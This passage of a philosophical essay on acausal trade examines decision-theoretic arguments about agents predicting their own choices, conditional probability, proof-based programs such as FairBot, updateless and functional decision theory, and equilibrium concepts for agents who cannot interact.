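Deciding may not even require supposition. *Confession of a causal decision theorist* proves that no theory of this form can give the answers many causal decision theorists want in both of two cases. In the first, an agent who thinks a deterministic theory D is more likely true than false can endorse it by raising her hand or deny it by leaving her hand down, and she cares only about being right. It seems obvious that she should raise her hand. In the second, she cares about H, the proposition that the state of the world in 1900 together with D entails that she raises her hand. She badly wants H to be true and would slightly prefer to leave her hand down. Since she can't influence H, two-boxers should tell her to leave her hand down, however much more she cares about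 H.

The second verdict requires H to be no more probable on the supposition that she raises her hand than on the supposition that she doesn't. But if she raises it, H is true whenever D is, and if she leaves it down, H and D can't both be true. This gives a chain:

P_raise(D) ≤ P_raise(H) ≤ P_down(H) ≤ P_down(not D)

So endorsing D is no more likely to be correct than denying it, which contradicts the first verdict. Someone who insists on both verdicts needs a theory that does not rank acts by what to expect when one supposes that one performs them. This would mean rejecting premise (1), at least as the general formula expresses it, and the objection to acausal trade would fail at its first step.

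### Whether an agent can predict its own choice

In the example, the agent assigns a probability of 60% to its own act while it is still deciding. Several philosophers think no rational agent can have such a probability. If they are right, and if P(my partner gives | I give) just is P(we both give) divided by P(I give), then p is undefined for anyone who is deliberating. Premise (4) would then be true of every possible partner, including an exact copy.

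In a 1977 paper that Hájek quotes, Spohn, then still a two-boxer, dismissed as absurd the idea that people assign probabilities to acts they can perform or not as they please. He argued partly from betting. The odds people accept normally reveal their probabilities, but the odds don't matter when the bet is on one's own act. Suppose a causal decision theorist in the giving game, where giving costs 1 unit, can buy a ticket that pays out only if she gives. She will pay 10 units for a ticket that pays 12, since she can then give and come out 1 unit ahead. She won't pay 0.1 for a ticket that pays 0.6, because the gain of 0.5 doesn't cover the cost of giving. She accepts the worse odds and refuses the better ones, so no betting rate reveals how likely she thinks she is to give.

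Hájek replies that this shows only that probabilities aren't betting rates. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, he would probably lie awake worrying. A bet can interfere with the event being bet on, and bets on one's own choices are an extreme case.

In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi replies to the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz and defends the prohibition. In a passage that Hájek quotes, Levi argues that a rational agent who assigns probabilities to her own options must be certain that she will choose rationally. She must therefore rule out every option that a rational agent would reject. Levi counts an option as available only if it is compatible with everything the agent fully believes, so the rejected options are no longer available. The principles of choice then have nothing left to exclude. On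 this argument, an evidential agent that faces a copy of itself and knows that EDT favours giving would have only one option.

This argument has several weak points. A rational agent may doubt that she is rational, or that she will still be rational when she chooses. Even if she is certain that she will choose rationally, she may not yet have worked out which choice that is. And being sure that one won't do something doesn't make one unable to do it. For example, Hájek can be certain that he will order the red wine and still be able to order the white.

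Price defends the prohibition differently, arguing that from the agent's own point of view there is no evidence about how she will choose. Hájek answers that she usually has more evidence than anybody else, since she knows how she chose in the past and can notice which way she is leaning. Price has since suggested that agents may have probabilities for their acts while they deliberate, but that these probabilities play no part in the decision. Allowing them at all would give up the original prohibition.

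For separated traders, the most awkward consequence is that the prohibition spreads. Hájek points out that if you believe your twin will choose as you do, you can't have a probability for his choice without having the same probability for your own. Looser connections have a similar effect. When p and q differ, the probability r that the partner gives fixes the probability that the agent gives:

P(I give) = (r − q) / (p − q)

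With p = 0.8, q = 0.3 and r = 0.6, this is 0.6. An agent that isn't allowed to have a probability for its own act must therefore lack one of the other three numbers. If it keeps p and q, it can't have a probability for what its partner will do, even though the partner is a separate agent in another universe. Hájek also imagines that you learn a lot about somebody's decision problem, form a view about what that person will do, and then discover that the person is you. It would be odd if your probabilities vanished at that moment. Two copies of one program could easily be in this position if each had studied the program's past behaviour before learning that it was running that program.

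Defenders of the prohibition can accept all this. Their best argument may be another of Spohn's, that a model of a decision doesn't need probabilities for the agent's acts, because the agent does what it likes best no matter how probable that act was. Savage's theory doesn't need them, but Jeffrey's does as he states it, and Hájek argues that CDT sometimes does too.

CDT can need conditional probabilities in a variant of the giving game where an outside donor pays each agent 2 extra units if both give. Giving is then better by 1 if the partner gives and worse by 1 if the partner keeps, so CDT recommends giving when r is above one half. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.3, r is above one half exactly when the agent is more than 40% sure that it will give. If the agent starts out 45% sure, r is 0.525 and giving looks better, but if it starts out 35% sure, r is 0.475 and keeping looks better.

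The philosopher Brian Skyrms models deliberation as a process in which an agent raises its probability for acts that look better than its present state of indecision, recalculates, and repeats this until it settles. In this game, an agent who starts with a 45% probability of giving would end up giving, and one who starts at 35% would end up keeping. The probabilities an agent assigns to its own acts therefore affect its decision in this theory, though one may dislike how much the initial leaning matters.

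Part of this dispute may be verbal. *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* argues that the prohibition holds in a model that defines probabilities by betting behaviour, as Frank Ramsey did, but that a trivial extension of the model removes it. On this view, Joyce's rejection of the prohibition rests on how he uses words such as "intention", "prediction" and "belief". If so, it would be strange if the outcome of the dispute determined whether separated agents can make decisions.

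### Conditional probability without the ratio

An evidential decision theorist can grant that she has no probability for giving if she denies that p is a ratio. Hájek (2003), in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, argues that the ratio formula, P(A and B) divided by P(A), is not a definition of conditional probability. He asks how probable it is that a fair coin lands heads, given that he tosses it fairly. The answer is obviously one half. But he hasn't said whether he likes tossing coins or intends to toss this one, and a reasonable person might assign no probability at all to his tossing it. Both numbers in the ratio are then missing, so the formula can't give the answer of one half.

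Someone might object that we can know a ratio without knowing its terms, just as we can know that two children who balance on a seesaw weigh the same without knowing their weights. Hájek replies that the children do have weights, whereas the probability that he will toss the coin may not exist. Someone might also object that the ratio is one half however we fill in the missing numbers. Hájek thinks this abandons the formula, because it uses the one half to decide which ways of filling them in are legitimate.

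Quantum mechanics provides an example that is harder to dismiss as a quirk of ordinary language. It implies that a certain particle has a one-half chance of being spin-up, given that a physicist measures its spin in a certain direction, but it does not give the chance that the physicist will decide to make the measurement. Experiments confirm the conditional chances very well, and people use them without a theory of physicists' decisions.

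Hájek proposes to reverse the usual order and take conditional probability as the basic notion, with its own axioms. One of these, from a system by the philosopher Karl Popper, is a multiplication rule:

P(A and B, given C) = P(A, given B and C) × P(B, given C)

An unconditional probability is then a probability given something that is necessarily true. The ratio formula follows whenever its terms are defined and the condition has a probability above zero. Hájek treats the formula as a constraint on conditional probabilities that does not apply when its terms are undefined.

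In the giving game, this allows an agent to have p = 0.8 and q = 0.3 with no probability for giving. Giving is still worth 1.4 and keeping 0.9, because Jeffrey's formula uses only p, q and the payoffs. Hájek quotes the philosopher Dorothy Edgington, who calls it absurd that an agent should have to work out how likely it is to do something before judging what would follow if it did. Jeffrey understood conditional probabilities as ratios, so allowing them without a probability for the act changes his theory, but it doesn't change the advice he would give whenever the ratios exist.

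Taking p as basic doesn't determine its value. In the coin example, the coin's fairness justifies the value of one half, however likely the toss is. Similarly, the program shared by two copies justifies the value of p because it guarantees that their outputs match, however likely either output is. An agent who knows nothing comparable about its partner can assign any p and q without violating the axioms.

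### An option that the agent is sure it won't take

Agents who do have probabilities for their acts face a related problem. If an agent becomes certain that it will keep, P(I give) is zero, and so is P(we both give). The ratio formula then requires dividing zero by zero, so EDT leaves the value of giving undefined. *Confession of a causal decision theorist* mentions zero-probability acts but sets them aside as a technicality.

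An agent that has just made up its mind may want to check its reasoning, but it can't if its only alternative has no defined value. An agent that started out certain it would keep could never discover that giving was better.

A conditional probability can be meaningful even when its condition has probability zero. Suppose someone picks a point at random on the surface of a perfectly spherical Earth. The chance that it lies on the equator is zero, because the equator has no area. But given that it lies on the equator, the chance that it is in the western hemisphere is surely one half. Hájek also considers someone who learns that a die has landed on an odd number. She now gives zero probability to an even number, but she can still say that if it landed on an even number, then it landed on an even number.

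If conditional probability is basic, an agent who is certain that it will keep can still have a value for p. But the multiplication rule then reduces to 0 = p × 0, which is true for every p, so the agent can coherently set p at 1 and conclude that it should have given, or set p at 0 and conclude that it was right to keep. Agents that prove facts about their own acts face a similar difficulty, discussed in the next section.

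Some philosophers avoid the problem by requiring that rational agents never give zero probability to anything possible. An agent would then always leave some small chance of giving, and the ratio would exist. However, its value depends on what the small chance is a chance *of*. Take two copies of a program, each 99% sure that it will keep:

- If the remaining 1% is the chance of a hardware fault that strikes each machine independently, then one copy's giving is evidence only that its own machine failed. Both p and q are 0.01, giving is worth −0.97 and keeping is worth 0.03.
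- If the remaining 1% is doubt about what the program will conclude, then the copy that gives learns what both of them concluded. Now p is 1 and q is 0, so giving is worth 2 and keeping is worth nothing.

The probability of giving is the same in both cases, but EDT recommends opposite actions. Game theorists often use small chances of error to handle moves that a rational player would never make. This is harmless in many games, but in a game between copies it removes the dependence between their choices that made giving attractive. To evaluate deliberate giving, an evidential agent has to suppose that it gives deliberately and that its partner has gone through the same deliberation.

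### When the stated accuracy is the wrong conditional

Even when every ratio exists, a reader may take the wrong ones from a story about a predictor. Suppose that the partner in the giving game gives exactly when it predicts that the agent will give, and that each of its predictions has a 90% chance of being right. This does not establish that p is 0.9 and q is 0.1. If they were, giving would be worth 1.7 and keeping 0.3, so an evidential agent would give.

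But a claim about how often predictions are right tells the agent how probable its act is given the prediction. EDT needs the probability of the prediction given the act. To get from one to the other, the agent also has to know how often the partner predicts giving. Suppose that it does so in only 1% of cases. In 10,000 games, the results would on average be:

| | I give | I keep | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
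| **Partner predicts giving, and gives** | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| **Partner predicts keeping, and keeps** | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| **Total** | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

In each row, the partner is right 90% of the time. But among the 1,080 games in which the agent gives, the partner gives in only 90, so p is about 0.083. Among the 8,920 games in which the agent keeps, the partner gives in 10, so q is about 0.001. Giving is now worth about −0.75 and keeping about 0.003, so an evidential agent keeps, as a causal one would.

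*Newcomb's many problems* (Levi 1978, first published in 1975) is an apt title here, since a single figure for accuracy is compatible with many different decision problems. The ambiguity matters less in the original Newcomb problem because the prizes are so unequal. With the same 90% accuracy and a predictor who expects one-boxing in 1% of cases, the evidential formula still values one box at about 83,000 dollars and two boxes at about 2,100. EDT favours two boxes only if the predictor makes either of its two predictions less than about once in 9,000 cases. In the giving game, EDT favours giving only if the gap between p and q exceeds one third, which at this accuracy requires the partner to predict giving in roughly 5.4% to 94.6% of cases.

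It also matters which probabilities stay fixed while the agent deliberates. If the agent is certain that every prediction has a 90% chance of being right whatever it decides, then the probability that it will give can't rise above 90% or fall below 10%. Jeffrey's smoker is in the same position, because his genes fixed his odds of continuing to smoke. If the agent can instead resolve to give and become almost certain that it will, it has to treat the 90% as a fact about past games that may no longer hold once it has resolved. It then needs another reason to think that its partner foresaw the resolution.

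A complaint that the story is underspecified is therefore justified when the story gives only an accuracy figure, but the missing information need not be precise. Hájek, following the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, represents a vague opinion as a set of probability functions, one for each legitimate way of making it exact. Suppose the agent knows only that its partner predicts giving in between 10% and 90% of games. The gap between p and q is at least 0.48 on every function in the set, so an evidential agent can give without settling on one of them. If the set also includes functions on which the partner predicts giving in only 1% of games, keeping has the higher expected utility on some of them. EDT then gives no single answer, and the agent has to find out more about its partner or choose without one.

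## Choosing by logical dependence instead of causes or conditional probabilities

On the weak reading of premise (2), an agent can compare its options only if it has causal structure or conditional probabilities. That is false if the agent can find out what to expect from each option in some other way, and logic might provide one. If the agent's act and its partner's act are outputs of the same computation, or of provably related ones, the agent may be able to prove what its partner will do if the agent gives.

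### Programs that read each other's code

The clearest examples come from a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the players submit programs instead of choosing moves themselves. Each program receives the other's source code as input, and the two outputs determine the payoffs. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz coined the term "program equilibrium" for a pair of programs where neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

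Suppose both players of the giving game submit a program that gives if the other program's code is identical to its own and keeps otherwise. Both programs then give, and each player gets 2 units. A player who submits anything else faces a program that keeps, so that player gets at most 0. The pair is therefore a program equilibrium, even though keeping is better in each column of the payoff table.

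This program is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) notes that a stray comment in one player's version of the code would make both programs keep. A program could instead run its opponent and copy its choice, but when two such programs play each other, they run each other endlessly and neither returns an answer.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot that searches for a proof instead. FairBot gives if it can prove, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent gives to it, and otherwise it keeps. (Arithmetic is enough because one can code a program as a number and express facts about its output as facts about numbers.) As long as the axioms prove only truths, FairBot never gives to an opponent that keeps.

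When FairBot plays against FairBot, both programs give. This is surprising because each program's choice seems to depend on the other's being settled first, which would make both searches fail and both programs keep. Critch reports that he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and that all of them either expected both programs to keep or gave a bad argument for the right answer.

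### Why two FairBots give

The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. It concerns formal systems that include basic arithmetic, and in plain words it says:

*If a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", then it can prove S.*

This is surprising because "if S is provable, then S is true" sounds like a harmless statement of trust in the system. Critch gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem. If a system could prove "if the Riemann hypothesis is provable, then it is true", it could also prove the hypothesis itself, even if the hypothesis is false.

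The proof of the theorem uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "If L is provable, then S." Suppose the system can prove that S is true if S is provable. It can then reason that if L is provable, it can also prove that L is provable, by checking the proof. S follows from these two, so S would be provable too, and therefore true. The system has now proved that if L is provable, then S, which is L itself. Since L is provable, S follows.

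For the FairBots, let A be "the first FairBot gives" and B be "the second FairBot gives".

1. If A is provable, then B is true, because the second program gives if it can prove that the first one does. Similarly, if B is provable, then A is true.
2. If "A and B" is provable, then A is provable and B is provable.
3. So if "A and B" is provable, then "A and B" is true.
4. The system can prove step 3 by reading the two programs. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove "A and B".
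5. Each program's search therefore finds a proof that the other gives, and both give.

Neither output causes the other, and no step in the argument assigns a probability. The programs also don't have to be copies of each other. Barasz and colleagues point out that FairBots written in different programming languages will give to each other, and that FairBots using different formal systems can do so under certain conditions.

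The argument depends on what the programs try to prove. Suppose a program keeps if it can prove that its opponent keeps, and otherwise gives. By the same five steps, with "keeps" in place of "gives", two of these programs both keep. Here the form of the rule determines which of the two consistent outcomes occurs.

### Programs with limited computing time

No computer can search through proofs of every length, so Critch considers a FairBot that only searches proofs of up to k characters. If k is too small for two such programs to complete any proof, both keep.

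Critch's version of Löb's theorem applies to a statement p(k) that depends on a number k, such as "two FairBots with limit k give to each other". Suppose the system can prove, for every k, that p(k) is true if it has a proof of at most f(k) characters. Then the system can prove p(k) for every k above some threshold, if f(k) grows fast enough. With an efficient proof system, f(k) should only need to grow faster than the logarithm of k. A FairBot with limit k can use every proof of up to k characters, so f(k) is k, which grows much faster than the logarithm. Two FairBots with a large enough limit therefore give to each other.

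The result also covers two programs with different code and different search limits. Each must give if it finds a proof that the other gives, and must search further when the other's code is longer. Both programs then give once both limits are large enough.

Running such a program could still take impractically long, since the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. Barasz and colleagues ask whether their results imply that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, and answer "no, not yet". They mention the long computations, but their main reason is that the programs can rely on a perfect exchange of source code.

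Critch argues that these programs are a problem for CDT. If two FairBots in separate rooms print their answers at the same moment, neither printout affects the other, so by causal reasoning one of them would do better to print "keep". Critch says this outcome is logically incoherent, because no program can keep against a FairBot that gives. Causal decision theorists can give the same answer they gave about copies of one program.

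Causal decision theorists can recommend that a player *submit* FairBot, since the opponent's program will read whatever she submits. As Critch notes, each program benefits because its opponent has read its code, and the reading happens before that program has worked out its own output.

### Whether FairBot decides anything

One objection is that FairBot only executes a rule. A chess program does too, but it compares moves. FairBot has no utilities and never works out what it would get by keeping, so it compares nothing. It would still give to its copy if giving meant losing 100 units instead of 1. FairBot therefore doesn't decide, by premise (1). The person who submits it does, but she has causal reasons for her choice.

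FairBot also gives to a program that always gives, although it could keep and get 3 units instead of 2. Barasz and colleagues correct this with a program called PrudentBot, which gives only if it can prove that its opponent gives to it and, in a slightly stronger system, that its opponent keeps against a program that always keeps. PrudentBot gives to FairBot and to other PrudentBots, but not to the program that always gives.

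Some readers may think it unkind to exploit such a trusting opponent. Barasz and colleagues reply with the example of someone with a cold deciding whether to go out and infect other people. One can describe the virus as "cooperating" by not mutating into something worse, but nobody thinks they owe it anything in return.

PrudentBot takes account of whether its opponent's giving depends on anything, but its designer still did all the weighing of payoffs. These programs show that the outputs of separate computations can provably depend on each other. To refute premise (2), an agent has to use proofs of this dependence to compare its options.

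### Choosing by proof

A proof-based agent chooses by logical dependence. For each possible output, it assumes that its own program returns that output and derives the resulting payoff, then returns the output with the highest payoff. The Arbital article *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists* presents this method as one of several logical decision theories, on which agents choose as if they controlled the logical output of their algorithm. It also describes PrudentBot as a special case of what looks like a more general rule of this kind.

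Suppose that an agent of this type plays the giving game against its copy. It knows the payoff table, and it knows that the other machine is running the same program on the same input. It can then reason:

- Suppose my program returns "give". Then the other machine returns "give" too, and I get 2 units.
- Suppose my program returns "keep". Then the other machine returns "keep" too, and I get 0.

The agent returns "give". It has compared what to expect given each option, as premise (1) requires, without assigning any probabilities. It has assumed that the acts have the payoffs in the table, but not that either act causes the other. So if this comparison counts as sound reasoning, premise (2) is false even on its weak reading.

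An objector could say that a proof is just a conditional probability of 1, so the agent does have conditional probabilities. Premise (2) would then survive, but premise (4), that no usable conditional probabilities connect the partners' acts, would be false of copies. The argument that relies on both premises therefore fails for copies whether or not a proof counts as a conditional probability.

### The five and ten problem

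The trouble with proof-based choice is that an agent can sometimes prove absurd things about the options it rejects. In the standard example, an agent can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. Suppose that it goes through a list of possible comparisons and acts on the first one it can prove, and that the list begins with this one:

*If I take the five, I get 5 dollars, and if I take the ten, I get nothing.*

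In the logic of these proofs, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false, so the second half of the comparison can be true even though it looks false. If the agent can prove the comparison, it takes the five and not the ten, which makes both halves true. So if the comparison is provable, it is true. The agent's system can prove this from the agent's code, so by Löb's theorem it can prove the comparison itself. The agent finds the proof and takes the five without having believed anything false.

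The theorem that leads two FairBots to give can therefore also lead an agent to choose badly. In the giving game, an agent facing its copy could prove "if I give, I lose 1 unit, and if I keep, I get 0". Both copies would then keep, and the statement would be true because neither gave. This resembles the problem in the last section, where an agent certain that it would keep could coherently assign any value to p.

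Checking the sensible comparison first would solve the problem in this example, since the agent can easily prove that the ten-dollar bill is worth 10 dollars. But in a more complicated case, the agent may not know which comparison is sensible.

A better remedy is to add a rule that the agent immediately takes any option it can prove it won't take. If the axioms are consistent, the agent never uses this rule. If it could prove that it wouldn't take the ten, it would take the ten, and tracing its computation would prove that it did, so the axioms would contradict themselves. The rule also blocks the absurd comparison. If the agent could prove that taking the ten gets it nothing, it could combine this with the proof that taking the ten gets it 10 dollars and conclude that it won't take the ten, which would lead to the same contradiction.

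An agent with limited time has to search for these forbidden proofs a little further than it searches for comparisons, or it could accept an absurd comparison. The rule also doesn't help an agent that can prove nothing about its partner. According to Arbital, proof-based choice has "weird edge cases" and captures the intended idea only some of the time.

### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) also starts from the agent's own program. The agent has access to its source code S and to an input X, which contains all its memories and observations, and must choose an output. Dai asks what follows if S returns Y instead of Z when given X.

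As a consequence, any program that calls S with input X receives Y, and so does any program that calls a different subroutine logically equivalent to S. Dai treats the physical world as a program that contains S. A world with two copies playing the giving game is then a program that calls S twice with the same input. If S returns "give", both calls return "give", and the agent gets 2 units.

Most of the time, an agent can't trace all the consequences of an output. Dai therefore assumes that it has a "mathematical intuition" that supplies a probability distribution P_Y for each output Y. The agent returns the output that maximizes

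Σ P_Y(E) × U(E)

where E stands for a possible history of all the programs the agent cares about.

The agent still needs probabilities, with a separate distribution for each output. These distributions are not defined as ratios of other probabilities, so the agent doesn't need a probability for its own act, and the dispute about whether it can have one doesn't arise. They fit the general formula behind EDT and CDT, with "suppose that S returns Y" as the supposition. Someone who follows Hájek in treating conditional probability as basic could reasonably call them conditional probabilities. But they also have to express uncertainty about mathematics, such as what a long computation will return, and Dai describes how to handle this uncertainty as an open problem.

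People later called the theory updateless because the agent doesn't revise its probabilities based on its input. Dai's example is counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for 100 dollars. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent 10,000 dollars, but only if it predicts the agent would have paid on heads. Suppose the agent starts with 100 dollars and the predictor is never wrong. An agent that pays ends up with nothing on heads and 10,100 dollars on tails, an average of 5,050. An agent that refuses ends up with 100 either way. Dai's agent pays even after seeing the coin land heads, because it evaluates its output across both cases. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, CDT and EDT agents would refuse at that point, although they would have seen the value of agreeing beforehand.

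In a later version of the theory, the agent chooses a whole policy at once. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) formalizes this. The agent calculates the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs, picks the best mapping, and then looks up the output for its actual input. This is useful when two copies receive different inputs, for instance because one has a blue hat and the other a red one. What S returns for "blue" doesn't logically settle what it returns for "red", but a policy of giving regardless of hat color covers both.

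The theory doesn't recommend cooperating with everyone. In the comments on Dai's post, one participant imagines two people who each design an AI to play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which neither AI can see the other's code. He thinks it isn't irrational for people to defect in such a game, so they should design AIs that defect, even if that means adding an exception to the decision algorithm. Two AIs with similar algorithms might then defect because their designers had no reason to expect any logical dependence.

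### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose in *Functional Decision Theory* that an agent treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would yield the best outcome. An agent facing its psychological twin therefore cooperates, because both compute the same function. Soares and Levinstein describe functional decision theory (FDT) as a generalization of Dai's theory.

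Yudkowsky and Soares call this kind of logical dependence subjunctive dependence, and explain it with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both are working out 6288 + 1048 and one displays 7336, the other will too, even if their designs differ, unless something like a cosmic ray upsets one of the circuits. The match is therefore almost certain, and it isn't a coincidence.

This relation separates two cases that EDT and CDT each treat alike. Someone using FDT takes one box in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor has modelled her decision function, but she smokes in the smoking gene example, because a gene doesn't model anything. Yudkowsky and Soares support the distinction by imagining that someone offers a causal decision theorist a binding commitment to take one box, which takes effect before the prediction, and another not to smoke, which takes effect before the cancer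 spreads. She would accept the first and refuse the second, so the cases differ even by her own standards.

FDT also needs the probabilities of outcomes given that the function returns a certain output. Arbital calls the theory "formally incomplete" because nobody has a full account of how to calculate them. The existing methods, such as proof-based choice and timeless decision theory, cover only special cases. Timeless decision theory uses a causal graph in which one node stands for the algorithm's output, and calculates the probabilities as if something intervened on that node. It therefore still uses causal machinery, although an arrow from a mathematical fact to two separate machines doesn't represent a physical cause.

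| Method | How the agent evaluates giving | Causal structure | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot** | It doesn't, but gives if it can prove that the partner gives | None | None |
| **Proof-based choice** | Derives the payoff from the premise that its program returns "give" | None beyond the payoffs | None |
| **Updateless decision theory** | Averages over possible histories, supposing that its program returns "give" | None beyond how the world-program runs | A distribution for each output |
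| **FDT in general** | Averages over outcomes, supposing that its decision function returns "give" | Not specified | Probabilities given a logical fact |
| **Timeless decision theory** | Sets the node for the algorithm's output to "give" | A causal graph with a logical node | Interventional probabilities |

Some of the probabilities that an agent needs are not conditional on its act. Suppose that an agent using FDT plays the giving game with a stranger. Let m be the probability that the stranger runs the same algorithm on the same input. If the stranger runs some unrelated program, let r be the probability that it gives. Then

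value of giving = 2m + (1 − m)(3r − 1)

value of keeping = (1 − m) × 3r

and giving is better by 3m − 1. The agent gives if m is greater than 1/3, and r makes no difference. In EDT's terms, m is just the gap between p and q. Logic tells the agent what follows if the stranger runs its algorithm, and the agent only has to estimate how likely that is. This is easier to think about than p and q, but it is still a probability about someone it has never met.

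### Supposing that a computation returns what it doesn't

If a deterministic program returns "keep" on a certain input, it is mathematically impossible for it to return "give" on the same input. An agent using any of these theories therefore has to suppose something impossible about at least one of its options. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks this is a serious gap in FDT. His *On Functional Decision Theory* is based on his referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected the paper.

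Schwarz points out that mathematicians already reason from impossible suppositions when they assume a claim to derive a contradiction. In such reasoning, anything that follows mathematically from the supposition would be true, and everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If FDT recommends taking one box, then on the supposition that it recommends taking two, the opaque box would be empty, but would also contain a million dollars and a round square.

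An agent that hasn't yet worked out its own output can reply that it doesn't know which supposition is impossible. When it supposes that its program returns "give", it infers that its copy's program does too, because the programs are identical. That inference is sound whatever the program actually returns. But the five and ten problem shows that an agent may also find inferences that aren't sensible, so this reply needs a rule about which inferences to use.

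Schwarz also doubts that the agent's beliefs after such a supposition would still be probabilities. The agent would presumably remain certain of the axioms of arithmetic, which imply that the supposition is false. Any agent with limited time has a similar problem, since someone who hasn't multiplied two large numbers is unsure of the product even though the axioms determine it. Schwarz's objection still counts against Yudkowsky and Soares, because they use Joyce's theorem, which derives probabilities and utilities from preferences and requires the probabilities to be coherent.

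He also asks how much else should change under the supposition. If an agent supposes that its function returns "give" when the gift is worth 3 units, should it also suppose that the function returns "give" when the gift is worth 2? If it does, it might give in one game because of what giving would bring in another.

Arbital argues that there is no real world in which the agent does what it doesn't do, so a description of that world can't be false, and the agent is free to imagine it "in whatever way produces the greatest wealth". The only constraint is that what the agent expects from the option it takes should match what happens. This constraint is too weak, because the agent that took the five-dollar bill met it by expecting 5 dollars and getting 5 dollars. That agent couldn't have known which way of imagining the ten would make it richer without already knowing what would follow from taking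 the ten.

Schwarz suggests that agents could avoid impossible suppositions by supposing "I am the kind of agent who gives", which is possible. But an agent would then need a reason to expect its partner to be of the same kind. That reason would have to lie in how the two became alike, so the agent would be relying on the evidence and common causes that EDT and CDT already use.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) says that a full statement of FDT would require both a theory of these impossible suppositions and a notion of similarity between algorithms. Two programs are not similar enough just because they agree on one input. A program that always gives will match an agent that decides to give after careful thought, but the program would have given even if the agent had decided not to.

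Logicians are still working on how to reason from impossible suppositions, for example in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026). Until decision theorists agree on how to do this, the case against premise (2) depends on examples like the two copies, where a short proof gives the answer.

### Whether the advice is any good

Schwarz also thinks FDT gives "insane" recommendations. Suppose someone could ruin you by revealing a secret, but will keep quiet if you pay one dollar. You will never be in this situation again. According to Schwarz, you should obviously pay, but FDT tells you to refuse, because a blackmailer who is good at predicting people would probably have left you alone if you were the type to refuse. Schwarz answers that you are already being blackmailed, so avoiding blackmail is no longer an option.

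In another of his examples, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So FDT recommends having children, which makes him miserable, whereas someone following CDT would have none and be happier.

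A commenter objected that some of these situations are logically impossible. If the blackmailer predicts perfectly, he never blackmails someone who would refuse. And if every ancestor followed FDT for the same reason, the chain has to begin with someone who had no such reason. Schwarz replied that he meant his predictors to be reliable but not perfect, so the blackmailer may still blackmail someone who would refuse.

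They also disagreed about what counts as doing well. Schwarz accepts that selfish agents who follow FDT often do better on average across a population, partly because people don't try to blackmail them. He prefers to ask which theory gives better results in a given decision problem, however the agent came to face it, but admits he can't prove this is the right test. No theory can do best in every environment, since someone might reward or punish agents for using a particular theory. Barasz and colleagues prove a similar result for a class of programs that includes FairBot and PrudentBot. If two of these programs ever behave differently, some third program in the class gives when it plays one and keeps when it plays the other.

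The blackmail example differs from acausal trade because the victim already knows that the demand has arrived, while an agent in the giving game hasn't seen what its partner did. So one could reject FDT's advice about blackmail and still accept its advice about copies. Schwarz rejects both, and thinks each twin should betray the other. He says that someone who wanted to build agents that cooperate with their twins could make them care about each other and let them follow CDT. In the giving game, an agent that valued each of its partner's units at more than a third of one of its own would give for causal reasons, though this would be altruism rather than trade.

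The forum post *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* offers a more conciliatory reading, suggesting that the recommendations seem much less strange if seen as something like "cooperating with your past self" instead of as decision theory. This fits the blackmail case, where a person might have resolved in advance never to pay. It fits the case of two copies less well if nobody ever made such a resolution. A copy that derives 2 units from one output and 0 from the other is making a decision, even if a bad one, and isn't following an earlier plan.

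## A worked model of trade between agents who cannot interact

Each agent in the giving game chooses based on what it expects the other to do. Each choice might make sense on its own even if the two agents' expectations were inconsistent with each other. That inconsistency would be a good reason to call acausal trade incoherent, and game theory provides a way to check for it. An equilibrium is a set of choices, or of beliefs about choices, in which no player has a reason to choose differently. If the giving game has an equilibrium in which both agents give, the trade is at least consistent.

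### Nash and correlated equilibria

In a Nash equilibrium, each player does what is best given the probabilities of the other's acts. Those probabilities stay the same whatever the player does, so the two choices are probabilistically independent. Keeping is then better by 1 unit, as it is for an agent who follows CDT, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to keep.

Correlation between the choices is not enough to change this. In 1974 the game theorist Robert Aumann introduced correlated equilibria, in which a mediator can draw a pair of acts at random and tell each player only its own part. The mediator's distribution is a correlated equilibrium if neither player gains by disobeying. Suppose the mediator draws "both give" 45% of the time, "both keep" 45% of the time, and each of the mismatched pairs 5% of the time. A player who hears "give" thinks it 90% likely that its partner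 heard the same. Obeying is worth 3 × 0.9 − 1 = 1.7 units. Disobeying is worth 3 × 0.9 = 2.7, because the partner already has its instruction and will probably follow it. The player therefore disobeys, as it would under any distribution in which the mediator ever tells a player to give.

### Spohn's definition

*Dependency Equilibria* (Spohn 2007) instead compares the expected value of each act given that the player chooses it. Under the mediator's distribution, the partner gives with probability 0.9 if the player gives and 0.1 if the player keeps, so giving is worth 1.7 units and keeping is worth 0.3. The player assumes that the dependence holds whichever act it chooses, whereas in a correlated equilibrium it assumes that disobeying the mediator would break the dependence.

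Let P be a joint distribution, which assigns a probability to every pair of acts. The evidential formula then gives the value of an act a to a player as

V(a) = Σ P(b | a) × u(a, b)

where the sum runs over the partner's acts b. As a first attempt, P is a dependency equilibrium if, for both players, every act with a probability above zero is worth at least as much as every alternative.

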